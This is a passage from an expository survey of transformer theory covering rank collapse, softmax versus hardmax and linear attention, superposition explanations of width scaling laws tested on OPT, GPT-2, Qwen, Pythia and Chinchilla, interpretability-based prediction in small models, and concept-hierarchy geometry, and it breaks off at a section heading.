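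*Attention Can Hold Tokens Apart* (2026) constructs weights for which a later token settles permanently away from the line on which the first token lies. This can happen when the value matrix has a single largest eigenvalue, meaning that it stretches one direction more than any other, but not when the largest eigenvalue is repeated. Geshkovski and colleagues used the identity as the value matrix for simplicity, which ruled out this outcome because all the identity's eigenvalues are equal.

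### Rank collapse

In *Attention is not all you need*, Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) proved a similar result without assuming fixed norms or identity matrices. They studied networks of attention layers with no feed-forward blocks and no skip connections, the additions that carry the residual stream past each block. In such a network, all the token vectors converge to a single vector. A matrix with identical rows has rank one, so this convergence is called rank collapse.

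Let ρ be the size of what remains after subtracting the best common vector from every token. With one head per layer, each layer satisfies

ρ after ≤ *c* × (ρ before)³

where *c* depends on the size of the weights and the dimension of the head. If *c* = 1 and ρ starts at 0.5, the bound is 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and less than 10⁻⁸ after three. The cube appears because the attention weights themselves depend on the tokens. When the tokens are nearly alike, their attention patterns differ only by something of order ρ², so all positions compute nearly the same average. Multiplying those small differences by the differences between the tokens gives ρ³.

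The bound guarantees collapse only for small weights and a small starting ρ, although Dong and colleagues saw collapse much more widely in experiments. They also proved that skip connections can prevent it, because one path through the network skips every attention layer and leaves the input unchanged. But they proved only that some weights preserve the differences between tokens (setting all value matrices to zero is enough), not that training finds such weights. Feed-forward blocks can slow the collapse.

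Dong and colleagues concluded that layer normalization plays no role in the loss of rank, since it only rescales and shifts vectors. That conclusion does not carry over to networks with skip connections, where the position of the normalization layer affects the size of the blocks' accumulated output relative to the skip connection's contribution. A larger ratio means a greater loss of rank. *Transforming Rank* (2026) measured this ratio at initialization in 384-layer networks and found it was 14 under Post-LN and 2.4 under Pre-LN. Post-LN networks are also more prone to collapse during training, according to *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse* (2026), which followed 48-layer networks as they collapsed and found that the gradients reaching their earlier layers had almost vanished.

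Experiments that alter the skip connection support the main theorem. *Controllable AI* (2026) multiplied the skip connection by a number λ in two frozen pretrained models, the transformer ALBERT and the non-transformer Mamba. The token vectors collapsed only when λ was close to zero, and recovered as λ moved away from zero in either direction. *Force without transmission* (2026) produced collapse in small Pre-LN language models with 12 and 24 layers by gradually changing the strength of the skip connection during training. These results are good evidence that the skip connection prevents collapse in several kinds of network, but none comes from a large decoder such as Llama or Qwen.

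### Clustering in pretrained models

The prediction that tokens in a deep model become alike has held in some models but not others. *Revisiting Over-smoothing in BERT from the Perspective of Graph* (2022) found an average cosine similarity above 0.9 between tokens in the last layer of ALBERT and RoBERTa, two relatives of BERT that read text in both directions. *A Study on Transformer Configuration and Training Objective* (2022) reports that OPT, a family of decoders from Meta, largely avoided this, while the image model CLIP did not. The proposed explanation is that OPT has to predict a different token at each position, so its vectors must remain distinct, whereas CLIP needs only one vector for a whole image. This is plausible, but OPT and CLIP differ in many other ways.

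*OrthoRank* (2025) contains a more direct test on current designs, using three sizes of Llama 2 (7 to 70 billion parameters), Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 70B. Tokens grew more similar to the first token, an attention sink, as they passed through the layers, but their similarity to the token at position 50 had no consistent trend. If all the tokens were gathering at one point, both measures should have risen.

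This counts against a single cluster in the Llama family, but not against several clusters, because comparisons with one reference token cannot reveal them. *Dynamical Properties of Tokens in Self-Attention and Effects of Positional Encoding* (2025) looked for groups of tokens with similar directions. In a 24-layer model whose weights were constrained during training to satisfy the theory, such groups persisted into the deeper layers, even with feed-forward blocks and LayerNorm. GPT-2 had similar groups without any constraints. These results are compatible with the Llama result, but predicting several temporary clusters is much weaker than predicting a single cluster. Many accounts of language would also predict some grouping of related tokens. A theory that predicted the number of clusters, or the layer at which two of them merge, would be easier to refute.

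### Replacements for softmax

Softmax gives every token some weight, which makes exact results hard to prove. Theorists often replace it with hardmax, which comes in two versions. Unique hardmax selects one of the highest-scoring tokens, usually the leftmost, and averaging hardmax divides the weight equally among all of them. Linear attention drops the exponential and uses the scores themselves as weights. A smaller change is to keep softmax but multiply every score by log *n*, where *n* is the number of tokens. For three tokens with scores of 2, 2 and 1, the weights are:

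| Attention | Weights | What it makes provable |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.42, 0.42, 0.16 | Little without further assumptions |
| Unique hardmax | 1, 0, 0 | Limits on what a transformer can compute |
| Averaging hardmax | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | Constructions that count or simulate a computer |
| Linear (scores divided by *n*) | 0.67, 0.67, 0.33 | Exact descriptions of training |
| Softmax with log *n* scaling | 0.43, 0.43, 0.14 | Constructions that work at every length |

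Lin and Barcelo (2025), in *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers*, explain what the two kinds of hardmax can do. The yes-or-no questions that a transformer with unique hardmax can answer about a text all belong to AC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve. Such circuits cannot decide whether a string contains an even number of *a*'s (parity) or more *a*'s than *b*'s (majority). A transformer with averaging hardmax can solve majority, because averaging over all tokens gives the fraction that are *a*'s. The problems it can solve all belong to TC⁰, a larger class whose circuits can also take majority votes.

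Linear attention makes the equations of training simple enough to solve in some cases, and it underlies much of the theory that in-context learning resembles gradient descent.

### How large a lead the top token needs

The softmax formula for the invented name-finding head also shows how far hardmax can be trusted. For a token that leads *n* − 1 equal rivals by a gap *D*, it gives a weight of

1 / (1 + (*n* − 1)e^(−*D*))

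With a gap of 10, the top token's weight is 0.96 at 1,000 tokens. Hardmax would give 1, so it is a good approximation here. At 100,000 tokens, the same gap gives a weight of only 0.18. Raising the weight to 0.95 would take a gap of about 14.5, and each further tenfold increase in length adds 2.3 to the required gap.

The required score gap grows slowly with context length, but scores have a ceiling, so beyond some length the gap can't be large enough. QK-Norm, which Qwen3 uses, makes the ceiling easy to calculate. With 128 dimensions per head, it gives queries and keys a norm of √128 each before learned scaling. After the usual division by √128, no score can exceed about 11.3. If the other tokens are unrelated to the query and score about zero, the top token can hold a weight of 0.95 only up to about 4,300 tokens. Learned scaling can raise this limit, so the actual limit depends on the trained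 weights and may differ between two families with the same architecture.

A proof that assumes hardmax may therefore apply to a real model only up to some sequence length. Assuming that all competing tokens score equally is pessimistic, since most tokens in a text may score far below the strongest competitor. But an attention sink is a strong competitor at every length.

Multiplying the scores by log *n* removes the limit. The factor e^(−*D*) becomes *n*^(−*D*), so with a gap of 2 the attention weight is 0.999 at 1,000 tokens and approaches 1 as the text gets longer. With a gap of exactly 1, it stays near one half. Standard attention has no such factor, so a theorem that assumes it describes a modified transformer. For texts up to a fixed maximum length, larger query and key weights can have the same effect.

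### Carrying proofs from hardmax to softmax

*The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) uses this option. It starts from the fact that the total difference between softmax and hardmax weights is at most 2*n*e^(−*D*), where *n* is the number of tokens and *D* is the gap between the highest score and the next distinct one. For a gap of 10, the bound is 0.09 at 1,000 tokens. At 100,000 tokens it is about 9, which is useless because the total difference can never exceed 2.

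They then build a hardmax transformer that can simulate any computer program by writing out intermediate steps (a chain of thought). Every entry of its residual stream is −1, 0 or 1, so the dot products of queries and keys are whole numbers, and different scores cannot be arbitrarily close. Multiplying the query and key weights by *c* multiplies every gap between scores by *c*², so the *c* needed grows more slowly than the logarithm of the maximum length. In earlier constructions, the gaps shrank as a power of the length, so the weights would have had to grow as a power of the length to compensate.

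Softmax still introduces small errors, which could build up over many layers. Extra feed-forward blocks prevent this by moving any entry within a quarter of −1, 0 or 1 back to that value. With these blocks, the proof holds for up to around 10³⁸ tokens when activations and attention weights are rounded to bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, but the network's depth and width must grow with the logarithm of the maximum length. The construction has no normalization layers, although Brösamle and Eckstein argue that one could adapt it to include them.

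Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, avoid hardmax, which they call "a rather unrealistic assumption". Their transformer simulates a machine whose memory is a few counters, because softmax can count by averaging over all tokens. The proof covers inputs of any length but requires log *n* scaling and, for arbitrary inputs, a special relative position encoding. Brösamle and Eckstein point out that simulating a computer this way can also take exponentially many steps.

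Other transfers from hardmax to softmax rest on different conditions. Gu, Yang and Zhou (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers for Maxout Networks*, pair each hardmax network with an otherwise identical one that uses softmax with scaled-up scores. They avoid the problem of length by fixing the number of tokens in advance. Zhou and Lu (2026), in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, obtain exact hardmax selection from softmax with a fixed number of bits, provided that softmax is computed using a particular finite-precision rule. They also assume that certain values are already in the model's memory when it starts.

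All these results concern what some choice of weights could do. None establishes that training finds those weights.

### A test on Sudoku puzzles

Brösamle and Eckstein used trained models to compare their softmax theory with an earlier hardmax theory. The earlier theory keeps the network's size fixed but needs numerical precision that grows with the length of the text. If a model fails on long texts, the earlier theory therefore suggests computing with more bits, while the softmax theory suggests using a larger network.

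In one experiment, small transformers were trained to solve difficult Sudokus by writing out every step of a standard search algorithm. A six-layer model trained on solutions of up to 16,384 tokens performed poorly long before it reached that length. The difficulty came from the length of the context rather than the algorithm, because another six-layer model learned the algorithm when it could periodically summarize its progress and continue from the summary alone.

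Moving from 16-bit to 32-bit activations made almost no difference. Adding two layers fixed the failure.

The failure of extra precision to help is more informative than the improvement from two more layers, which many theories would have predicted because larger networks usually perform better. The experiment does not refute the earlier theorem, which states that suitable weights exist but does not cover training. It does suggest that the hardmax theory is a poor guide to what limits trained models, at least for small models on this one task.

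### When softmax becomes linear

Softmax attention can also approach linear attention on long texts. Boursier and Boyer (2026), in *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime*, study a single attention layer whose input tokens are independent draws from one distribution. If the distribution is Gaussian and the number of tokens goes to infinity, the output is exactly a linear function of the query token.

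A one-dimensional case shows why the conditions matter. Suppose the tokens are numbers *z* drawn from a standard normal distribution, and a query of strength *q* gives each one a score of *qz*. Softmax gives larger numbers more weight, and with infinitely many tokens the weighted average is exactly *q*. But a weighted average can't exceed the largest token, which is typically about 3.2 in a sample of 1,000, so the linear formula is badly wrong for *q* = 5 at that length. Hardmax is the better approximation there because the top few tokens get most of the weight.

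The limit is linear only when the tokens are Gaussian. If each token is instead +1 or −1 with equal probability, the average in the infinite limit is tanh *q*, which levels off at 1. Boursier and Boyer prove that a long prompt approaches its infinite limit for a wider class of distributions, although their bound on the squared error falls more slowly when the tokens are more spread out. In this setting, the theorem extends results about training from linear attention to softmax. But tokens in ordinary text are neither independent nor Gaussian, and a large language model has many layers.

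Hardmax and linear attention describe opposite regimes. A head that retrieves one name from a long document needs a gap in attention scores that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the document's length, while a head that averages broadly needs moderate scores. One model can contain both kinds of head, so a theory that applies either idealization to the whole network will be wrong about some of the heads.

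### Gaps that shrink with length

Longer texts add competing tokens even when the gap stays fixed, and for some tasks the gap also shrinks. *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues, 2026) compares heads that select a token by its position with heads that select it by its content.

In their construction of a positional head, all keys start as the same vector, and rotary encoding turns each one by an angle that depends on its position. Fitting *n* positions around a circle leaves neighbours at most 2π/*n* apart. If the correct position scores 1, its neighbour scores at least cos(2π/*n*), so the gap is at most about 2π²/*n*², or 0.002 at 100 tokens. To give the correct position a weight of 0.95 against its two neighbours alone, the head needs a gap of about 3.6, so it would have to magnify its scores more than 1,800 times. A head that distinguishes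 eight letters can place them 45 degrees apart, which gives a gap of 0.29. This gap hardly depends on length if the positional rotation is slow.

Urrutia and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer on each of two tasks. In the number task, the model had to jump back the number of places given in the text. In the letter task, it had to find an earlier pair containing a matching letter. Accuracy on the letter task stayed above 90% up to 850 tokens, 53 times the training length, but the model barely generalized to longer inputs on the number task.

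With reasoning off, GPT 5.4, GPT 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed the same contrast on simplified versions of the tasks. At 100 tokens, all three scored below 10% on the number task and above 65% on the letter task. This agreement is impressive because the prediction came from a much simpler model, but it does not confirm the mechanism. Nobody outside the companies can inspect these models' attention heads, and counting back many places may be difficult for other reasons. Real rotary encoding also combines many speeds of rotation, which might separate positions better than a single circle does.

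### Harmless and decisive idealizations

An idealization is harmless if the error it introduces doesn't change the conclusion. Replacing softmax with averaging hardmax introduces no error when all scores are equal, because both then give every token a weight of 1/*n*. Lin and Barcelo note that counting results that use only this uniform attention therefore hold for softmax transformers on inputs of any length. Brösamle and Eckstein's construction tolerates small errors because it rounds them away. Similarly, assuming that the vectors entering a block have equal norms has little effect on a claim about their directions.

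Impossibility proofs are more fragile. A transformer with unique hardmax attention cannot compute parity, but a softmax transformer with suitable position encodings can. A larger gap between the scores does not extend the impossibility result to softmax, because softmax can also average over many tokens, which unique hardmax cannot do. More generally, Lin and Barcelo consider it unclear whether hardmax theory is a good approximation to what softmax transformers can express.

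Parity also shows why testing such theories only by their predictions is risky. Transformers have extreme difficulty learning parity, so anyone who derived "transformers fail at parity" from unique hardmax would have seen trained models apparently confirm it. Recent work that Lin and Barcelo describe instead attributes the failure to sensitivity, because changing any single letter changes the answer and training has trouble finding such functions. The prediction was correct and would probably have held across model families, but the unique hardmax assumption was not the reason the models failed.

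## A small-model theory tested on four model families

Transformers have trouble with parity, as one theory predicted, but the theory's main assumption was not the cause. A prediction of a specific number is less likely to be right for the wrong reason. One such prediction concerns how fast a language model's loss falls as the model gets wider. The loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. In many families, it falls with size as a power law, known as a neural scaling law. Liu, Liu and Gore explained this law with a toy model of superposition in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) and tested the explanation on OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia.

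### The toy model

The input is a list *x* of *n* numbers, one for the strength of each feature. Most are zero in any one example, because each feature occurs with only a small probability. A matrix *W* compresses the list into a vector *h* = *Wx* with *m* entries, where *m* is smaller than *n*. Column *i* of *W* is the direction in which the model stores feature *i*. The model then tries to recover the input with the same matrix:

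*y* = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and *b* is a list of learned constants. Training minimizes the squared difference between *y* and *x*. The number *m* corresponds to the width of a language model's residual stream.

The smallest such model shows why the ReLU is there. It stores two features in one dimension, the first along +1 and the second along −1. If only the first is present, with strength 0.7, then *h* = 0.7. The readings before the ReLU are 0.7 and −0.7, and the ReLU turns the second into a correct zero. Errors occur only when both features are present, which is rare if they are sparse. By contrast, a linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out.

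Liu, Liu and Gore controlled the amount of superposition through weight decay, which normally shrinks every weight a little at each training step. Training has few chances to lengthen the vectors of rare features, so ordinary weight decay shrinks those vectors to almost nothing. The result is weak superposition, in which only the most frequent features keep a vector and these vectors barely overlap. Negative weight decay makes the weights grow instead. This produces strong superposition, in which every feature keeps a vector and the vectors must overlap.

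The loss depends on the width *m* differently in the two regimes. Under weak superposition, the model represents only roughly the *m* most frequent features, and its loss is proportional to the total frequency of the rest. If the *i*-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*^α, with α above 1, the loss falls as 1/*m*^(α−1). An α of 1.5 gives a loss proportional to 1/√*m*, and an α of 2 gives 1/*m*. Under strong superposition, Liu, Liu and Gore found that the loss falls as 1/*m* for a wide range of feature frequencies.

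### Where 1/*m* comes from

If two unit vectors have random directions in *m* dimensions, we can choose coordinates so that the first vector lies along the first axis. Their overlap, meaning their dot product, is then the first coordinate of the second vector. The squares of the second vector's *m* coordinates add up to 1, and they all have the same mean because its direction is random, so the mean squared overlap is 1/*m*.

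Training cannot improve on this much if there are many more vectors than dimensions. Put all the dot products between *n* unit vectors into an *n*-by-*n* table. The diagonal entries are all 1, so the table's eigenvalues add up to *n*, and at most *m* of them are nonzero because the vectors have only *m* dimensions. The squares of all the entries add up to the sum of the squared eigenvalues. That sum is smallest when *m* eigenvalues all equal *n*/*m*, which makes it *n*²/*m*. Removing the diagonal and averaging over the other *n*(*n* − 1) entries gives

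lowest possible mean squared overlap = (*n* − *m*) / (*m*(*n* − 1))

which is also close to 1/*m* when *n* is much larger than *m*.

A simplified case shows how the overlaps affect the loss. Suppose 1,000 features have random unit vectors in 100 dimensions, and one feature is present with strength 1. The other features' readings are then typically about 0.1 above or below zero. A constant *b* of −0.25 removes nearly all of these readings but lowers the true feature's reading to 0.75. The squared error is 0.0625 for the true feature plus about 0.012 for the few overlaps above 0.25, or about 0.07 in total. In 200 dimensions, the overlaps are smaller by a factor of √2, and *b* can shrink by the same factor. Every error then shrinks by that factor too, so the total squared error halves.

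This argument holds whichever feature is present, so feature frequencies can change the size of the loss but not the rate at which it falls with width. However, it assumes that all features overlap about equally. If some features are far more common than others, training can reduce their overlap with other features, and the exponent may change. The argument also concerns the average error, whereas the capacity theorem of Garg and colleagues limits the error for every sparse combination of features.

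### From the toy model to language models

Because nobody has a list of a language model's true features, Liu, Liu and Gore used tokens as a substitute, treating each row of the unembedding matrix as one feature's vector. In models from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, the mean squared overlap between rows fell roughly as 1/*m*. They also fitted the models' losses as a power of width and found an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, where the theory predicts 1.

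A second estimate came from the 2022 Chinchilla study, in which DeepMind trained hundreds of models to measure how loss depends on parameter count and the amount of data. Converting its result from parameters to width gives an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06.

Language models use softmax and a logarithmic loss, whereas the toy model uses a ReLU and squared error. The argument can still hold for language models. If errors in the token scores are small and unrelated to the correct answer, they raise the loss by about half their variance. Interference between rows makes that variance proportional to the squared overlap, provided the length of the final vector stays about the same as the width changes.

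### How easily the overlap test could have failed

One size of GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a width of 1,024. Random unit vectors with these dimensions have a mean squared overlap of 0.000977. The lowest possible value is 0.000957, only 2% less. Both values fall almost exactly as 1/*m* as the width *m* grows, so even an untrained random matrix would pass the test.

The overlaps could still have been larger than 1/*m*. If every row had a cosine of 0.3 with some shared direction, two rows would have an average overlap of 0.09. The mean squared overlap would be about 0.009, nine times the random value, and would level off as width increased. The measurement is therefore evidence against the rows crowding strongly around one direction. It gives almost no evidence about whether training arranged them to reduce interference, which is the part of the theory about learning.

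The loss exponent was a harder test because the weak regime can produce many other values. Token frequencies in ordinary text are roughly proportional to 1/*i*. If a model with GPT-2's vocabulary represented only its *m* most frequent tokens, widening it from 768 to 1,600 would reduce the total frequency of the ignored tokens by about 18%, whereas a loss proportional to 1/*m* would fall by 52%. An exponent near 1 is therefore good evidence against weak superposition of tokens. It doesn't rule out weak superposition of other features whose frequencies fall more steeply, because an α of 1.9 would also give an exponent of 0.9.

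### Depth as a rival explanation

In the tested families, wider models are usually deeper as well, a difficulty that Liu, Liu and Gore discuss. A fit that uses only width may attribute an improvement to width when it came from additional layers.

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, give depth a term of its own. They write the loss as

*L* = *c*₁/τ^(1/3) + *c*₂/*m* + *c*₃/ℓ + *L*₀

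where τ is training time weighted by the learning rate, *m* is width, ℓ is the number of layers, and *L*₀ is the loss that no model can avoid. They attribute the first term to the strong nonlinearity of softmax when the correct distribution is concentrated on a few tokens. The width term comes from superposition. The depth term comes from averaging: if many layers make similar corrections with independent errors, the squared error of their average falls as 1/ℓ. On their account the three exponents are fixed, while data and architecture change only the coefficients.

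This weakens the original width-only test, although Liu and Gore still accept the original explanation of the width term. Their fit to Pythia gives *c*₂ = 539 and *c*₃ = 7.26. Pythia-410M has a width of 1,024 and 24 layers, so its width term is 0.53 and its depth term is 0.30. Pythia-12B, the largest Pythia model, has a width of 5,120 and 36 layers, so its width term is 0.11 and its depth term is about twice as large, at 0.20.

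The effects of width and depth can be separated in Pythia only because the two don't always increase together from one model size to the next. The 1B and 1.4B models have the same width of 2,048 but 16 and 24 layers, and their fitted depth terms differ by 0.15. The 2.8B and 6.9B models both have 32 layers but widths of 2,560 and 4,096, and their width terms differ by 0.08. These few comparisons are limited evidence for two separate terms. Liu and Gore used six Pythia models to fit three constants at this step, and they acknowledge that the evidence on width and depth is weaker than the evidence on training time.

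Farseer, another set of models built to study scaling, provides no such comparisons because its width is exactly proportional to its depth. This means 1/*m* and 1/ℓ differ only by a constant factor, so any division of the loss between them fits equally well, including one that attributes none of it to width.

Increasing the training data can also look like an effect of width. When width and depth grow together, the number of parameters grows as *m*³. If a developer increases the training data in proportion, the data term falls as 1/*m* even though it has nothing to do with superposition. Pythia avoids this problem because all its models trained for 143,000 steps with the same batch size.

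### An exponent close to one, but not quite

Liu and Gore mostly fix the exponents at their theoretical values, but they also report fits with free exponents. For Farseer, the fitted exponent for parameter count was 0.30 ± 0.01, which corresponds to 0.90 ± 0.03 for width *m* because parameter count grows as *m*³.

| Models | What the fit allowed for | Exponent for width |
|---|---|---|
| OPT, GPT-2, Qwen, Pythia | Width alone | 0.91 ± 0.04 |
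| Chinchilla | Parameters, converted to width | 0.88 ± 0.06 |
| Chinchilla | Width, depth and data separately | 0.87 ± 0.06 |
| Farseer | Parameters and data, converted to width | 0.90 ± 0.03 |

Liu and Gore call their results broadly consistent with the theory. But all four estimates of the exponent are close to 0.9, and each is at least two standard errors below 1. The estimates are not independent, since two use Chinchilla. The theory is also meant to be exact only for large, well-trained models. The shortfall could come from a small correction that disappears at greater width, or the true exponent could be 0.9, which would need a different derivation.

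Choices in the analysis also affect the fits. Liu and Gore excluded the 80 highest-loss runs from the 404 Farseer runs, choosing that number because it made the fitted constants most precise. They had a reason to exclude some runs, since short training does not follow the predicted law, but setting the exclusion rule before fitting would have made the test stricter.

The toy models do not always give an exponent of 1. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026), whose authors include Liu and Gore, varied the width of a related model from 32 to 512 and found an exponent of 1.30 ± 0.01. It describes the result as roughly inverse to width and in close agreement with the earlier theory. But doubling the width reduces the loss by 59% with an exponent of 1.3 and by 47% with an exponent of 0.91. If both exponents count as successes, the theory rules out much less than one that predicts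 1 with a limit, set in advance, on how far real models may depart from it.

The free coefficients make the theory even more flexible. The width coefficient is 539 ± 52 for Pythia and 381 ± 8 for Chinchilla, and the depth coefficients are 7.26 ± 1.11 and 2.98 ± 0.21. Some difference is expected because the models have different tokenizers and their losses come from different texts. Still, the theory does not determine either coefficient for a new family, so it can predict how the loss changes from one size to another but cannot yet predict that family's loss from its architecture.

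### Explanations based on the data

In an older group of theories, the power law comes from the training data. If text draws on many skills or facts whose frequencies follow a power law, and a model learns the common ones first, the model's loss also follows a power law, with an exponent that depends on the data. Weak superposition belongs to this group.

Liu and Gore cite a calculation from the statistics of language that predicts an exponent of 0.14 to 0.19 for training-set size. They report that the measured exponent matches this prediction early in training but is closer to 1/3 later. They suggest that each theory is right in its own regime, with data determining the exponent while the model's output distributions are still flat and softmax determining it once they become peaked. This is reasonable, but it makes both theories harder to refute unless someone specifies where one regime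 ends. The comparison also concerns the exponent for data, so it doesn't settle what determines the exponent for width.

### What would separate the explanations

The most direct experiment would be to train models at several widths with the number of layers, the data and the number of steps fixed, then repeat this at several depths. If superposition sets the width term, the part of the loss that depends on width should fall as 1/*m* at every depth. If depth caused the apparent effect, widening alone should help much less.

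A second experiment would change the feature frequencies, for example by training on artificial languages with more or less uneven vocabularies. If superposition is strong, the coefficient should change but the exponent should stay the same, within the range of frequencies where the toy model gives 1/*m*. Theories that derive the exponent from the data predict that it would change too. Changing the amount of superposition in a language model would test the mechanism itself, since weaker superposition should make the exponent depend on the data again.

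*The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the first design. Sun and colleagues trained small language models in 152 shapes, varying the ratio of width to depth within each of twelve parameter budgets from 0.3 million to 50 million. Liu and Gore's formula implies that the best ratio is constant, so the best depth should grow as the cube root of the budget. Sun and colleagues found that it grew as the budget to the power 0.46. At that rate, a budget five times larger would multiply the best depth by 2.1 instead of the predicted 1.7.

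This is some evidence against the formula, but the formula concerns large models and these are small. The experiment also changed more than shape, because each attention head had four dimensions, so wider models had more heads, and Sun and colleagues adjusted the feed-forward width to keep the budgets equal. The models read text as bytes, with a vocabulary of 256. A model at least 256 wide can give every token its own perpendicular direction, so its unembedding rows don't have to overlap.

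Sun and colleagues propose that a model with a good shape amplifies errors less. They measured how strongly a model's output responds to small changes in its input. At budgets of 10 million parameters and above, this response correlated with the loss across shapes at 0.95 or higher. At 1 million and 1.6 million, the correlations were slightly negative, −0.19 and −0.06. The response is therefore another possible explanation for the larger models' losses, but the experiment does not show that changing it would change the loss.

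### Predicting what a newly trained model will do

The scaling theory predicts a smooth trend that most theories of model size would also have to reproduce. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) studied a behavior that varies between individual models. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses, then used each model's attention patterns to predict how it would classify a kind of string absent from the training data.

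Two rules fit all the training examples. One accepts a string if it has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. The other also requires correct nesting, so that no closing parenthesis comes before its partner. Every model reached at least 99% accuracy on ordinary examples. Strings such as "())(" have equal counts but bad nesting, so the first rule accepts them and the second rejects them. Some models accepted nearly all of these strings and others rejected nearly all of them, even with the same architecture and training examples.

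Li and colleagues looked for attention heads that track nesting. At each position in a string, they checked whether closing parentheses outnumbered opening ones up to that point, which violates the nesting rule. They counted a head as tracking nesting if its attention from the final token separated these violations from the other positions in at least 80% of the relevant training-type strings. They predicted that a model with such a head would follow the nesting rule on the new strings.

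Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a qualifying head rejected more than half of the badly nested strings. Of all the models that rejected more than half, 68% had a qualifying head. The head was therefore a reliable sign that a model had learned the nesting rule, but a model without one had not necessarily learned the other rule. None of the one-layer models had a qualifying head, and none learned nesting.

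The comparison with a simpler predictor is more informative. Li and colleagues scored each predictor by the probability that it ranks a model that follows the nesting rule above one that does not. A score of 0.5 is chance.

| Predictor | Other models with the same settings available | New combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a nesting head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
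| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When the predictor had already seen similar models, depth, number of heads and weight decay predicted a new model's behaviour better than internal evidence did, so there was no need to look inside it. For models with a new combination of settings, that advantage disappeared, and the internal evidence still helped. The second case is more relevant to a new model family, although all 270 models shared one basic architecture and one task, so they differed far less than Llama and Gemma do. General attention statistics also predicted behaviour slightly better than the nesting heads did, so successful prediction does not depend on interpreting those heads correctly.

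The heads did not always cause the behaviour they predicted. When Li and colleagues forced all heads to spread their attention evenly, models with one type of nesting head, which always attends to violations, correctly rejected fewer badly nested strings. Models with another type, which attends to violations only if the string ends on one, correctly rejected more. The second type predicted the nesting rule but interfered with it. A prediction about behaviour can therefore hold across a population of models even when the obvious account of the mechanism is wrong.

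A second population of 79 models learned to turn English statements into questions. One of the rival rules moved the first auxiliary verb to the front, and the other moved the main clause's verb, as in "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?" Li and colleagues predicted that models with an early head attending to the main verb would choose the second rule. Of the 59 models with such a head, 76% did. This is only modestly higher than the share among all 79 models, which the reported precision and recall imply was about 67%. Among the 20 models without the head, the share was about 40%, so the head's presence helped somewhat to predict the rule.

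These predictions were easier to set up than most predictions about large language models would be. Li and colleagues knew the competing rules in advance and could train hundreds of models, since even the largest parenthesis classifiers had only about 153,000 parameters. They expect individual heads to have less distinct roles in larger models. For ordinary text, nobody knows all the rules a model might have learned.

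## Comparison with random baselines: the geometry of concept hierarchies

Researchers can check how severe a test is by running a random baseline, which repeats the measurement on shuffled, invented or untrained material. A dispute over how language models arrange concepts such as "animal", "mammal" and "dog" shows how much the conclusions depend on the choice of baseline.

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, derived a relation between the vectors of such concepts and reported it in Gemma and LLaMA-3. They predict that a parent concept's vector is perpendicular to the difference between the child's vector and the parent's:

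(mammal − animal) · animal = 0

On this account, the vector for "mammal" is the vector for "animal" plus a perpendicular part that distinguishes mammals from other animals.

### Where the prediction comes from

The derivation concerns only the model's last step, in which the unembedding matrix turns the final vector into token scores. A concept is a set of tokens, so "animal" is the set containing "dog", "eagle" and so on.

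Park and colleagues require that adding the vector for "animal" to the final vector makes animal words more likely without changing the odds between any two of them. A vector that raised the odds of "dog" over "eagle" would also carry information about which animal is meant. Softmax odds depend only on the difference between two scores, so every animal word must have the same dot product with the vector. All other words must also share one value, which a suitable choice of origin sets to zero. Park and colleagues then set the vector's length to the projection of an animal word onto its direction.

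The difference "mammal − animal" has a dot product of zero with every word outside "animal", and it separates mammals from other animals. It therefore represents a contrast among animals, which adding the "animal" vector must not affect. In the coordinates that Park and colleagues use, vectors that do not affect each other's concepts are perpendicular, so "mammal − animal" is perpendicular to "animal".

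The relation thus follows from the definition of a concept vector. Whether a trained model has vectors that fit this definition is an empirical question, and Park and colleagues expect the fit to be only approximate.

### The causal inner product

Yao and colleagues point out that angles depend on the choice of coordinates. The model's behaviour does not determine that choice for either unembedding rows or the keys of an attention head. It does not determine the origin for unembedding rows either, because subtracting the same vector from every unembedding row shifts all the scores for a given text equally, which leaves the softmax output unchanged.

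Park and colleagues base their choice on meaning. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed, as the language of a word and the sex of the person it refers to can. A causal inner product is a way of measuring angles that makes the vectors of causally separable concepts perpendicular. They estimate it by whitening the unembedding matrix, which takes two steps:

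1. Subtract the average row from every row.
2. Multiply by the inverse square root of the rows' covariance matrix, which gives the rows equal variance in every direction.

A vocabulary of four tokens at (4, 1), (4, −1), (−4, 1) and (−4, −1) has mean zero, with variance 16 along the first axis and 1 along the second. Whitening divides the first coordinate by 4, so (4, 1) and (4, −1) become (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the cosine between them falls from 0.88 to 0.

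Whitening has a similar effect in any model. It makes all the nonzero eigenvalues of the table of dot products equal, which is also the condition for the smallest possible overlap between unembedding rows. Whitening therefore produces some of the perpendicularity before any concept is measured. When Park and colleagues subtracted the average but did not whiten, the predicted relation did not hold in Gemma.

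### The evidence from Gemma and LLaMA-3

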